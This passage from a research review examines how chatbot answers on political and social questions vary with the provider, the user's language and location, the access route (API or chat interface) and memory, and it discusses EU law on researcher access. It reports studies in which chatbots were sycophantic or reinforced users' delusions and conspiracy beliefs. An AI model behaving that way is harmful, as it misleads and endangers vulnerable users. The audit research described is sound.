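The questionnaire was Smartvote, which asks Swiss candidates and voters about policy proposals and had 75 questions for the 2023 election. Barmettler gave it to language models and compared the answers of 66 of them with those of 184 members of parliament. Answers score 100 for yes, 75 for rather yes, 25 for rather no and 0 for no. A model's agreement with a party is

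$$100\left(1-\frac{\overline{(a_{\text{model}}-a_{\text{party}})^2}}{100^2}\right)$$

where the bar means the average over questions and party members. If a party's members all say yes, a model that says rather yes scores 93.75 on that question, and one that says no scores 0.

Nine leading models were then given official summaries of the proposals in 48 referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026, and voted yes or no on each. Agreement with a party was now the percentage of a model's votes that matched the party's recommendation. Cautious answers no longer earned partial credit, so the two agreement scores are not on the same scale. Barmettler therefore compared which parties each model agreed with most.

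For each of the eight models left after excluding Gemini, he correlated the model's agreement with each party with the party's rank from left to right. The average correlation was −0.77 on Smartvote, meaning that agreement fell towards the right. On the referenda it was +0.34, and the correlation rose for all eight models. Most models now agreed more with Die Mitte, a centrist party, than with any other. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points, and agreement with the centre-right FDP fell by only 6.

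Barmettler favors the explanation that models support progressive principles but become cautious about specific laws. Swiss left-wing parties often recommend change, so a model that rejects more proposals will look less left-wing even if it has no preference for the right. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral on eight. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

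Memorization is another possible explanation. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority in 97.9% of the referenda, and the results may have been in its training data. Barmettler replies that a memorized outcome does not determine which party a model agrees with. But if centrist parties were usually on the winning side, a model that copied the outcomes would look centrist. For the models with known release dates, agreement with voters was not significantly lower in referenda held after their release, but two of these models had only eight such referenda each. The questions also differed between Smartvote and the referenda, so the test can't isolate the effect of making a question concrete.

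The two tests give opposite impressions of how much the provider matters. On Smartvote, leading models from different families agreed with one another 92.3% of the time on average, more than politicians of the same party did. On the referenda, the share of yes votes ranged from 6% for Grok to 65% for Llama. The yes-or-no format exaggerates small differences, but not enough to explain the gap between this wide range and the near-consensus on Smartvote.

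### How far the objection reaches

The objection rules out direct comparisons between search engines and chatbots on most measures. Rönnback and colleagues counted unreliable websites per page, while Törnberg and Schimmel measured how often answers were closer to Democrats. These measures have no common unit, so we cannot use them to tell whether users gained influence when they moved from search to chatbots. Researchers can count names or concepts in both search results and chatbot answers, but those counts leave out which side an answer takes.

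Within chatbots, the objection is weaker. Fixed questions, simulated users and identical twins to measure noise do not require a list of results. If the same judge scores all the answers on the same scale, an auditor can compare the effect of changing the provider with the effect of changing the user. The ranking then holds for that scale, and another scale may reverse it. In this invented example, two users with opposite views ask two chatbots about abortion:

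| | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| User in favour of legal abortion | In favour, argues from rights | In favour, argues from health |
| User against legal abortion | Against, argues from rights | Against, argues from health |

The chatbots' stance varied only with the user, and their framing varied only with the provider. An auditor who scored only stance would conclude that the provider has no influence, even though each company's chatbot always argued in its own way.

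## What location and language mean for a chatbot

Search auditors often vary the user's country and language. Rönnback and colleagues found that neither mattered much for LGBTIQ+ queries compared with the choice of engine. That result is hard to apply to chatbots, because a chatbot may not have its user's location but always receives a message in some language.

### How a system learns where its user is

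Search engines can favour different pages in each region. They estimate a user's location from the IP address, the site's national version or region settings and, on phones, exact GPS coordinates. These signals may disagree. In *Location, Location, Location* (2015), Kliman-Silver, Hannák and colleagues had 50 machines across the United States send identical queries to Google's mobile site with the same false GPS coordinates. 94% of the results were identical, so Google evidently relied on the coordinates much more than on the IP addresses.

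The most obvious clue a chatbot has about the user is the language of the message. The provider can also estimate the user's location and pass it to the model in hidden text. If the chatbot searches the web, the pages it finds may depend on which region the search engine selects results for.

National rules on content are another way location can affect a chatbot's answers. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI says localisation includes respecting local laws and reflecting cultural norms and values. According to Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, OpenAI plans to adapt the global ChatGPT in the United Arab Emirates where Emirati law prohibits certain content, and to tell users when a restriction applies. Semafor gives the hypothetical example of a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content, where people who ask about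 gay rights might get a message instead of the usual answer. A rule like this could change the answer in every language.

Location data can affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with location. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, gave models geographically neutral questions and writing tasks and counted how often the answers mentioned places. For Llama 3.1-8B, the rate rose from 0.04% to 31.7% when the model received the user's location. The rate with location data was 21.3% for Qwen3-8B and 8.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even the placeholder "Unknown" raised the rate, by up to 72 times. An auditor who wants to simulate a user without a location should therefore leave out the location field.

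Researchers who use the API usually send no location, so many use language as a substitute, as Damião and colleagues did with ChatGPT in their European election audit.

### Separating language from country

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot about same-sex marriage in German from Germany and in French from France. In the simplest model, the stance score of an answer in language *l* from country *c* is

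$$y_{lc}=\mu+L_l+C_c$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $L_l$ the effect of the language and $C_c$ the effect of the country. The difference between the two answers is then

$$(L_{\text{German}}-L_{\text{French}})+(C_{\text{Germany}}-C_{\text{France}})$$

The auditor observes only the combined effect of language and location. If asking in German moves the answer two points to the left and being in Germany moves it two points to the right, the auditor sees no difference, even though both affect the answer. The country comparison in the LGBTIQ+ audit has this problem.

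An auditor can isolate the effect of country by asking the same German question in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The language is then constant, so any difference above the noise floor comes from the country. Asking the question in German, French and Italian within Switzerland isolates the effect of language. An auditor who does both can also check whether language has the same effect everywhere, as the formula assumes. The search audit on "ukraine biolabs" separated the two effects by doing both.

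Both comparisons concern the user's location, which is easy to confuse with the country a question is about. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) changed the country in otherwise identical political requests and found that this affected refusals, though the design cannot show that national regulation was the cause. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used only English and varied the political context between the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Because such experiments change the model's input, they do not show whether a person in Sydney and a person in London who type the same words get the same answer.

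### When location matters in search

Kliman-Silver and colleagues held language constant and varied location within one country. They sent Google 240 queries in English from 59 simulated locations: 22 states, 22 counties in Ohio, and 15 voting districts about a mile apart in and around Cleveland. All the machines had IP addresses from the same small range, so only the GPS coordinates differed. They ran two identical browsers at each location to measure how much results varied even when the location was the same.

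Location had a large effect on the results of the 33 queries for local places and services, such as "bank" or "hospital". After subtracting noise, 18–34% of these results differed between locations, and the share rose with distance. For 87 controversial queries, including "gay marriage" and "late term abortion", the differences were so close to the noise that the researchers could not confidently attribute them to location. The exceptions were broad terms such as "health" and "republican party". None of the 25 demographic features the researchers compared across the Cleveland districts, including income and ethnicity, explained why some districts got similar results.

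The Israel–Palestine audit, *Digital Gatekeeping*, compared countries instead. In spring 2024 its bots searched Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo through residential connections in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York. Half of the 54 queries were about the conflict (for example, "Hamas rapes"), and half were everyday ones (for example, "how to tie a tie"). The first set of bots differed only in location. Results differed more between bots in different countries than between bots in the same country, and the differences were larger for queries about the conflict.

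The next set of bots also used the main language of each country in their browser settings, and the differences grew, especially on Google. No bots used Hebrew settings in Brazil or Portuguese ones in Israel, so the audit couldn't detect whether the effect of browser language varies by country. A last set of bots visited 20 news pages before searching. This increased the differences significantly only on Google, which says it doesn't use browsing history for people who are not logged in.

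The researchers also had GPT-4o and paid workers rate the news articles from pro-Israel to pro-Palestine. GPT-4o rated many more articles neutral than the workers did. In both sets of ratings, the leaning of the news varied with the bots' location. On Google and DuckDuckGo, pro-Palestinian articles were rarer in the top three results than further down, and in the workers' ratings this difference was largest for bots in Israel. These findings are better evidence of a political effect than a count of changed links, but they depend on who rates the articles.

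That problem is more serious in a small British–American comparison. In *Case Study*, Gezici (2022) entered 38 controversial questions into the British and American news searches of Google and Bing. Three workers rated each article. By their ratings, both engines leaned conservative in the United Kingdom, by about one result in ten, and neither leaned significantly in the United States. Yet when Gezici compared the countries directly, one engine showed no significant difference, and the other showed one on only two of three measures.

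British workers rated the British results and American workers the American ones, so a difference in how the two groups judge articles would look like a difference between the countries' results. Agreement between workers was low, at about 0.3, and many questions were about American issues. About 97% of the American results were relevant, compared with roughly 60–66% of the British ones. The study is weak evidence about location, but it shows that two engines can be hard to tell apart within each country.

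These findings are compatible with the minor location effect that Rönnback and colleagues found for LGBTIQ+ queries. The United Kingdom, Germany and France have fairly similar laws and debates on the subject, while Israel and Saudi Arabia differ sharply on the conflict, and their news outlets cover it as a local story. The measures also differ, because Rönnback and colleagues counted unreliable and partisan sites instead of changed links. Their location effect was minor compared with the very large gap between Bing and Mojeek. Location probably matters most when a question is about a place or when countries disagree about the answer. Abortion and transgender rights could meet the second condition for some pairs of countries but not others.

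### Several languages, one chatbot

Most multilingual audits of chatbots vary the language and either hold location constant or have no location to vary. In one such audit, *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's chatbot (first called Bard, then Gemini) about the Russian regime. Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin when asked in Russian and 19% when asked in English. A safeguard that responds to language affects Russian speakers in Riga or Berlin as well as in Moscow, and an auditor who asks only in English will miss most of the refusals.

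Few other models seem to work this way. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), most models refused political questions at similar rates across languages. The exceptions were two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, which refused most often in Russian.

Alice, a voice assistant made by the Russian company Yandex, showed the opposite pattern in a small audit described in the Kyiv Independent. It endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused to answer 86% of the questions in English. The audit used only seven questions, according to the European Leadership Network's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, so each 86% may be six out of seven.

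A larger audit shows how quickly such differences can change. In *LLMs as information warriors?*, Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues (2024) asked three chatbots 28 questions about Russian disinformation, such as whether Ukraine had staged the Bucha massacre. They asked them in English, Ukrainian and Russian, in October 2023 and again in May 2024. They started a new chat for every question and sent everything from the University of Bern's network, so location stayed the same. The table gives the share of answers that fully matched the experts' answers in each round.

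| Chatbot | English | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Bard, then Gemini) | 64% → 75% | 96% → 61% | 56% → 25% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 46% → 64% | 64% → 54% | 46% → 57% |
| Perplexity | 61% → 96% | 64% → 89% | 4% → 82% |

In 2024, Gemini was 50 percentage points less accurate in Russian than in English, while Perplexity was 14 points less accurate. In Russian, Perplexity was 57 points more accurate than Gemini. Language and provider both had large effects on accuracy, and the effect of each depended on the other.

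Many of Gemini's failures in Russian were refusals in the broad sense. It gave no relevant answer to 29% of the questions, and often replied to others that nobody could say for certain. It gave this reply when asked whether the Azov regiment, a Ukrainian military unit, consists only of Nazis, a claim Bard had correctly denied in 2023. Perplexity got 4% in the first round because it could barely write Russian at the time.

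Makhortykh and colleagues recorded only one answer per question in each round, so they could not measure how much answers varied by chance, and a single answer shifts a result by almost four percentage points. Gaps of 50 points are very unlikely to be noise, but gaps of ten might be. The products have also changed since, and most of the questions had a correct answer, which many contested social questions do not. An earlier audit by some of the same researchers, *In Generative AI We Trust* (2023), did include claims from LGBTQ+ debates. Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues had ChatGPT and Bing Chat judge 25 statements in the same three languages, again from a single location or through a VPN set to it.

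Language can also determine which country's rules a chatbot describes. For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts about law and public services that named no country, such as "Legal protections against discrimination". They gave the prompts to four American and three Chinese models in English and Mandarin Chinese, and labelled all 2,520 answers by hand. Without further instructions, many answers compared several countries or stayed general. When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5% of answers to English prompts were based on American rules and 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts were based on Chinese ones. The table separates these results by where the models were developed.

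| Models | American rules, English prompt | American rules, Chinese prompt | Chinese rules, English prompt | Chinese rules, Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 69.6% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 58.8% |
| Chinese | 81.1% | 5.6% | 0.6% | 46.1% |

Changing the language moved these shares by 46 to 76 percentage points, while changing the developer's country moved them by less than 13. All seven models shifted in the same direction. The user's language matters more for this outcome than the provider's country, although the models also differed in how readily they defaulted to American rules.

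A chatbot that wrongly guesses a user's location from their language could mislead them on social questions. Someone in Taiwan, where same-sex couples can marry, might ask about marriage rights in Chinese and receive the rules of mainland China, where they can't. Wang and Suresh do not claim to have isolated language as the cause. The translated prompts may differ slightly in meaning, and providers may add hidden instructions about localisation.

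The language of a prompt can change how a chatbot frames the same facts. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 analyse a statement that Ukrainian civil society groups addressed to President Zelensky in 2019. Smirnov used the chat interface and supplied the same English document in two conversations, one with prompts in Russian and the other with prompts in Ukrainian. Both analyses correctly identified who had signed the statement and when. The Russian one called the signatories a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision", while the Ukrainian one described them as a professionalised civic elite that was restraining power "from below".

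The wording resembles how Russian state media and Ukrainian or Western sources describe such groups, which fits the idea that models pick up the slant of the text available in each language. But there was only one conversation per language, and Smirnov acknowledges that some of the contrast could be chance. *Same question, different history* (2026) has firmer evidence of a similar effect. When asked who deserved credit in historical disputes, models named lesser-known claimants significantly more often in the language associated with those claimants, but they named Newton, Bell and the Wright brothers almost every time in every language.

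The evidence on stance is mixed. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times each. They compared the models in all ten possible pairs to see which was further left on economic questions and which was more authoritarian on social ones. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order in four or five of the ten pairs, depending on the language and the scale.

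Some of these reversals mean little, because the two models had nearly the same score. Three of the models were from OpenAI, so some pairs compare models from the same provider. The general pattern held with new translations and paraphrases, but individual shifts changed in size and sometimes in direction. An audit in English therefore can't show which provider's chatbot is further left in Spanish.

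Levy Yeyati and colleagues also describe two earlier studies with different results on language. Helwe and colleagues gave the test to 15 models in 33 languages and also assigned the models different nationalities. The results varied about two and a half times as much across languages as across nationalities. This is one of the few chatbot experiments to vary language and country separately, but the country was only an instruction in the prompt, and machine translation may account for part of the language effect. Weeber and colleagues, in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), used 239 statements from tools that help voters choose a party and found very few significant differences between English, German, French, Spanish and Italian.

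Similarity between Western languages cannot be the whole explanation, because Levy Yeyati and colleagues found ranking reversals between three of the same five languages. The choice of questions probably matters too, and small shifts can reverse a ranking when models have similar scores.

Language is hard to attribute to either the provider or the user. An auditor would normally count it as the user's influence because it arrives with the message, but most people do not choose a language to get a different answer, and few can compare the chatbot's answers across languages. The provider can also reduce the differences, as Perplexity's improvement in Russian suggests. An audit should therefore report the effect of language separately from the effect of a user's stated opinions.

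### Changing only the connection

To isolate the effect of location, an auditor has to send the same words in the same language through a chat interface from several countries. Żatuchin (2026) did this for software recommendations in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*. In August 2026 he used ChatGPT without logging in, through connections in Berlin, Oslo, Istanbul and Tallinn, and asked questions such as which accounting software a freelancer should use. He asked each question six times under identical conditions.

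When asked in Turkish from Istanbul, ChatGPT always named Turkish products and never German ones. When asked in Turkish from Berlin, it still answered in Turkish, but it named German products in at least five of six answers and each of the Turkish ones only once. The IP address must have reached the system in some form, because nothing else about the question changed. Language also affected the answers. In English, ChatGPT named no local product in any of the 12 answers from Istanbul and Tallinn, although two of the Tallinn answers mentioned that the user was in Estonia. In Estonian, it named local products every time.

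In this case, the language largely determined whether ChatGPT adapted its recommendations to a country, and the IP address determined which country. For project management software, however, ChatGPT recommended global products in every language and city. Żatuchin suggests that accounting software differs because it depends on national tax law, but two product categories are too few to establish that. The study also collected only six answers per condition, and Żatuchin runs a company that sells this kind of measurement.

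If national law is what matters, answers about abortion or gender recognition could be affected too, since the laws differ between countries. The user's location might then change the legal facts in an answer, its stance, both or neither. No published audit appears to have varied only the user's IP address while asking a chat interface about contested social questions. It is therefore untested whether ChatGPT gives people in Warsaw and Amsterdam the same answer when they ask about abortion in identical English.

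## Whether an audit measures the product people use

Żatuchin could detect the effect of an IP address because he used ChatGPT's own website. If he had used the API, the address would probably not have reached the model, so the result of an audit depends partly on how the researchers accessed the chatbot.

"The provider's influence" can mean the influence of the model alone, the model with its system prompt and filters, or the whole product, including memory and web search. Most chatbot audits test only the model, because a program can send thousands of questions through the API cheaply. A logged-out conversation on the provider's website also tests the system prompt and filters. An auditor needs an account with a history to test memory.

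System prompts, filters and memory could change the comparison between provider and user in either direction. Suppose two models answer questions about abortion differently, but both companies use system prompts to require neutral answers on their websites. An audit through the API could then find a difference between providers that website visitors never see. The same audit would miss a difference on the websites if only one company used a filter to block such questions there. Memory could add to the user's influence, because the chatbot may already have information about someone's politics before they ask anything.

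Filters alone can make providers' chatbots respond differently. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of three chatbots' websites with questions about the European and American elections of 2024. Gemini blocked 98% of the questions and ChatGPT very few. Copilot's web page showed signs of a separate layer that stopped the model's reply and replaced it with a fixed message. This layer blocked 93% of questions about the European election in English, but only 23% in Greek. Three months later, the share in English had dropped to about 30%, a change the researchers noticed by chance. An audit of the underlying models would probably have missed all of this blocking.

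Some researchers try to rebuild the product from its parts. OpenAI has no API for the answers that ChatGPT's website gives, so *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) approximates them by combining OpenAI's separate moderation filter with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. This method can include only the parts that outsiders know about and can access.

### The same prompts through the API and the chat interface

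In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how much the missing layers matter. From March to May 2026, they sent identical prompts to seven systems through both the API and the chat interface. The systems were two versions of ChatGPT (GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking), three of Claude (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes.

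The researchers used nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Six cover general abilities such as school mathematics and common sense. Together these six have 28,659 questions, too many to put through a website repeatedly, so the researchers used 858 of them. The other three test factual knowledge, social bias and sycophancy. In the sycophancy test, people describe a personal conflict and the model judges whether they were in the wrong. A second version of each description reverses the moral roles, and a model that sides with the writer both times counts as sycophantic. None of the nine benchmarks measures how a chatbot frames contested social questions such as abortion.

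The controls resemble those of search audits. Companies may send different accounts to different versions of a model, so all requests came from one network and all accounts with a provider had the same type of subscription. The researchers turned off memory and chat history, and asked every question in a new conversation. They also turned off web search and other tools. Gemini does not allow this, so they added an instruction not to search. To keep model updates from affecting the comparison, a program waited until every session was ready, then submitted the prompt to all of them within seconds. The researchers removed formatting from the answers and graded both sets the same way. They ran every question five times by each route.

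API answers scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, with a standard error of 1.1. To check that the gap did not come from a few unusual benchmarks, systems or questions, Wang, Baumann and colleagues fitted the model

$$y_{ijk\ell}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_i+\gamma_{0j}+\gamma_{1j}x_i+u_k+v_\ell$$

$y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $x_i$ is 1 for the API and 0 for the chat interface, so $\beta_1$ is the average gap. The two $\gamma$ terms let each benchmark $j$ have its own difficulty and its own gap, while $u_k$ and $v_\ell$ account for some systems being better and some questions being harder. The gap remained significant and appeared in all seven systems, ranging from 1.9 points for Gemini in thinking mode to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

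The chat interfaces were also less consistent than the API. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through the interface. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the figures were 96.5% and 90.9%. An auditor who measures the noise floor through the API will therefore set it too low for the product, and may mistake chance differences between users for real ones.

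Gaps on individual benchmarks were often much larger than the average, and some were in the opposite direction. The largest was on the sycophancy test, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower in the chat interface than through the API, and Gemini in fast mode scored 19 points lower. These lower scores mean that the two chatbots sided with both versions of a story far more often in the chat interface. Most of the evidence that users sway political answers comes from API audits, so it may understate the effect for some products. This is a guess, because the test covered personal conflicts, not politics.

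The choice of route can also change which system comes out ahead. The table gives two examples, with scores in per cent.

| Benchmark | System | API | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| Social bias | GPT-5.3 Instant | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| Common sense | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4 | 88.3 |
| Common sense | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3 | 89.0 |

Across the nine benchmarks, the rankings from the two routes had an average correlation of 0.52. The correlation was only 0.11 on a test of general knowledge where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on one where scores ranged from 12% to 63%. An API audit can probably identify a provider whose results differ greatly from the rest, but it is a poor guide to the order of providers with similar results, as Törnberg and Schimmel's six models had when they were not told who was asking. Wang,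 Baumann and colleagues did not compare providers, because their subscriptions differed between companies.

The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the chat interface. Copies of the companies' system prompts circulate online, and adding these to the API requests lowered consistency from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the interface's level. But it hardly affected accuracy: for the five systems with a published prompt, the average accuracy gap, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. On the two benchmarks where they varied the randomness settings, none of the changes had a significant effect. Changing how long the models could reason mattered in only one of eight tests.

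The circulating prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so a system prompt could explain more of the gap than this experiment suggests. The researchers also could not verify that both routes used the same version of a model. If they didn't, part of the gap comes from a difference between models, and the API does not even give auditors the model that people use.

### Web search and the content of answers

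Web search can change whether the API or the website gives more accurate answers. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant on 401 questions about social bias and safety from two benchmarks, through the API and on ChatGPT's website without logging in. With search off, the website's answers were less accurate than the API's on both benchmarks. Turning search on reduced accuracy by up to 8 points, and on one benchmark the website then did better than the API. The model often answered a question in one setting that it had refused in another. An API audit without search may therefore misjudge both how often the product refuses and what its answers contain.

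None of these benchmarks shows whether the substance of a longer answer changes. The nearest evidence comes from health advice. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT and the API three times each. For GPT-5.4, which had web search, an answer from ChatGPT and one from the API shared 10.9% of their cited pages on average, compared with 17–18% for two answers from ChatGPT or two from the API.

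The medical content differed much less. The researchers listed the diagnoses, tests and other clinical concepts that each answer added to the patient's question. For GPT-5.3, the Jaccard index of these concepts was 0.615 between routes and 0.653 within a route. These concepts capture part of an answer's framing, so the result mildly supports API audits, which may represent an answer's content more accurately than its sources. But professionals agree more about health advice than about abortion, and a company has different reasons to intervene in answers on each.

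Auditors cannot correct API results by a fixed amount, because the difference between the website and the API varies by model. GPT-5.3 asked the user for more information in 76% of its answers on the website and 54% through the API, while GPT-5.4 did so in 52% on the website and 77% through the API. Safety layers do not always make the website's answers milder. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models personality questionnaires by both routes and recorded less hostility through the API.

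### Conversations about delusions and conspiracies

Testing with single questions also leaves out much of how people use a chatbot. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the API and the chat interface over 20-turn conversations. Its 14 scenarios included mania and psychosis, pseudoscience, and conspiracy theories about vaccines, UFOs and weather control. A language model, Kimi K2, played the user and talked to ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both the API and the chat interface, for a total of 56 conversations.

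On the website, research assistants copied every message by hand and used temporary chats so nothing carried over between conversations. Two assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and giving harmful advice) and four helpful ones, such as pushing back or referring the user to outside help. They rated the strength of each behaviour from 1 to 3.

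ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the chat interface, and the model referred the user to help 40 times as often in the interface. For ChatGPT-5, the differences were much smaller and in the opposite direction, with more harmful and less helpful behaviour in the interface. According to OpenAI's documentation, the API versions exist so that developers can evaluate the models used in ChatGPT.

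In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5. Judging by the other figures, the ratio through the API would have been about six or more. An API test would have correctly shown that the newer model was better, but greatly exaggerated the improvement. The same could happen in a comparison of two companies' models. ChatGPT-5 was still often sycophantic in the chat interface, with nearly one instance per reply.

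The API results also changed over time. In August 2025, a project called Spiral-Bench tested ChatGPT-5 through the API on the same scenarios and found roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar margin. Small differences in the set-up may have contributed, but the results for ChatGPT-4o were about the same on both dates, which suggests that OpenAI had changed ChatGPT-5 in the meantime. Chatbot auditors therefore need to test all providers at the same time, as search auditors do.

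The sample had only 14 conversations for each model and route. The two assistants' overall grades correlated at only 0.52, but the main results held with either assistant's grades and with GPT-5's.

### Simulated users and real accounts

All these tests excluded memory, either by turning it off or by not logging in. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) instead recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. Each logged in to their own account, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the answers into a survey. Nine prompts were requests for five recommendations each, such as films, restaurants or companies, and four were multiple-choice questions on medicine and ethics.

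For comparison, the researchers sent the same prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, as stateless API calls, in which the model has no record of earlier conversations. They also tried three kinds of simulated user. The History method placed random conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with chatbots, before the question. The retrieval method chose the past conversations most relevant to the question. The Profile method gave the model a description of the person asking.

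They measured the variety of the recommendations in 100 answers in three ways. One was the number of different options, which could range from 5 to 500. Another was how often the answers included the five most popular options. The third was Shannon entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is option *i*'s share of all the recommendations. Entropy is higher when the recommendations are spread more evenly over more options.

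Real users got more varied recommendations than the stateless calls did, on all nine questions and all three measures. When asked for companies, the stateless model named Tesla in 93% of its answers and Patagonia in 91%, compared with 35% and 37% of the answers real users saw. About two in three users did not see Tesla, so an auditor who used only the API would have wrongly concluded that the provider recommends it to nearly everyone.

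History and retrieval produced less variety than real accounts. Only Profile came close, and it usually produced more variety than real accounts did. Wang, Ho and Koyejo do not explain why, but the inputs may explain it. A conversation about a spreadsheet gives a model little basis for choosing a company to recommend, whereas a profile describes the user directly. Profile probably overshot because a full description of the simulated user always came right before the question. Many real accounts contain little information relevant to a given request, and the product may not use all of it.

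Fu and colleagues and Bhattacharjee and colleagues also gave models a written profile, so their estimates of how much users shape political answers may be too high for someone whose politics a chatbot could only infer from old conversations. They may be about right for someone who describes their politics in the message itself. Matching the overall range of real answers is also not enough to validate simulated users, because the profiles could still give conservatives answers that real conservatives do not get.

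The gap between 93% and 35% also can't be attributed to personalisation alone, because real users went through the chat interface, with its system prompt and other layers, and the stateless calls did not. Testing a group of new, empty accounts would have separated the effect of these layers from that of memory.

Another experiment avoided this problem by using only the API. Wang, Ho and Koyejo asked 514 multiple-choice questions ten times in stateless calls, which carry no context, and once for each of ten simulated users with a random conversation history. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one simulated user an answer that it had never given in the stateless calls. Even irrelevant past conversations can therefore change a model's answers, so stateless calls are a questionable way to measure what regular users see.

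### What auditors may lawfully collect

To audit the full product, researchers usually have to automate a website, and the provider's terms of service may forbid that. Wang, Baumann and colleagues kept to 150 questions every three hours to limit the load, and warned that anyone repeating the audit could face legal obstacles.

According to *Social-HUMINT* (2026), a study of social media, American courts have repeatedly ruled that collecting public data without logging in does not breach a platform's terms, because the visitor never agreed to them. The logged-out sessions of Encarnación and colleagues come closest to this situation. But a chatbot's answer does not exist as a public page until someone asks for it, and a court might treat it differently. An auditor has to log in and accept the terms to test memory, so the law offers the least protection for studying personalisation.

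The European Union's main law is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users. When Stanusch and colleagues reviewed the rules, Copilot was covered as part of Microsoft's search engine Bing. Gemini's position was unclear because it has its own web address but Google lists it among its services. The EU's AI Act adds little for chatbots built into such large services, because a service that manages its risks under the DSA is presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding duties unless significant other risks emerge.

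On 31 August 2026, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports in *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web.

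Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe two rights that researchers gain. Article 40(4) allows vetted researchers to request data to study systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate. The German organisation AlgorithmWatch already uses this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. Article 40(12) allows researchers without vetting, including those at nonprofits, to obtain data publicly accessible on the service's interface.

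It is unclear how much "publicly accessible" covers. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), an audit of what social media platforms give researchers, recommends clarifying the term and explicitly permitting researchers to scrape such data. The term is harder to apply to chatbots because normally only the person who asked a question sees the answer. Article 40(12) might support sock-puppet audits if regulators count any answer a visitor could get by asking, but it will be of little use for these audits if regulators count only what is already public.

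The designation may also leave out much of what people use ChatGPT for. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, relays an example from Politico in which a request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. By the same logic, the law might cover a search for the current rules on abortion but not a discussion of whether abortion is wrong. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the law could still cover such conversations, because OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems" and the chat function could count as one.

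Search engines of this size that use recommender systems must also offer an option that does not rely on profiling, which could help auditors indirectly. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, thinks that ChatGPT's temporary chats with memory turned off could satisfy this rule. If so, auditors could compare personalised accounts with an officially recognised baseline, though not a neutral one, because the chatbot still uses whatever the user reveals during the conversation.

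Auditors also need permission to run experiments, not just access to data. To measure how memory changes an answer, an auditor must be able to send the same question with and without memory. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require an API that reproduces the consumer product, while Wang, Ho and Koyejo ask companies for anonymised or synthetic user profiles. Access would also have to be similar across companies. Pinsent Masons describes ChatGPT as the first generative AI service under the DSA's strictest rules, so researchers who want to compare it with Claude may have a legal right to data only from ChatGPT's provider.

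## How the choice of providers and questions affects the result

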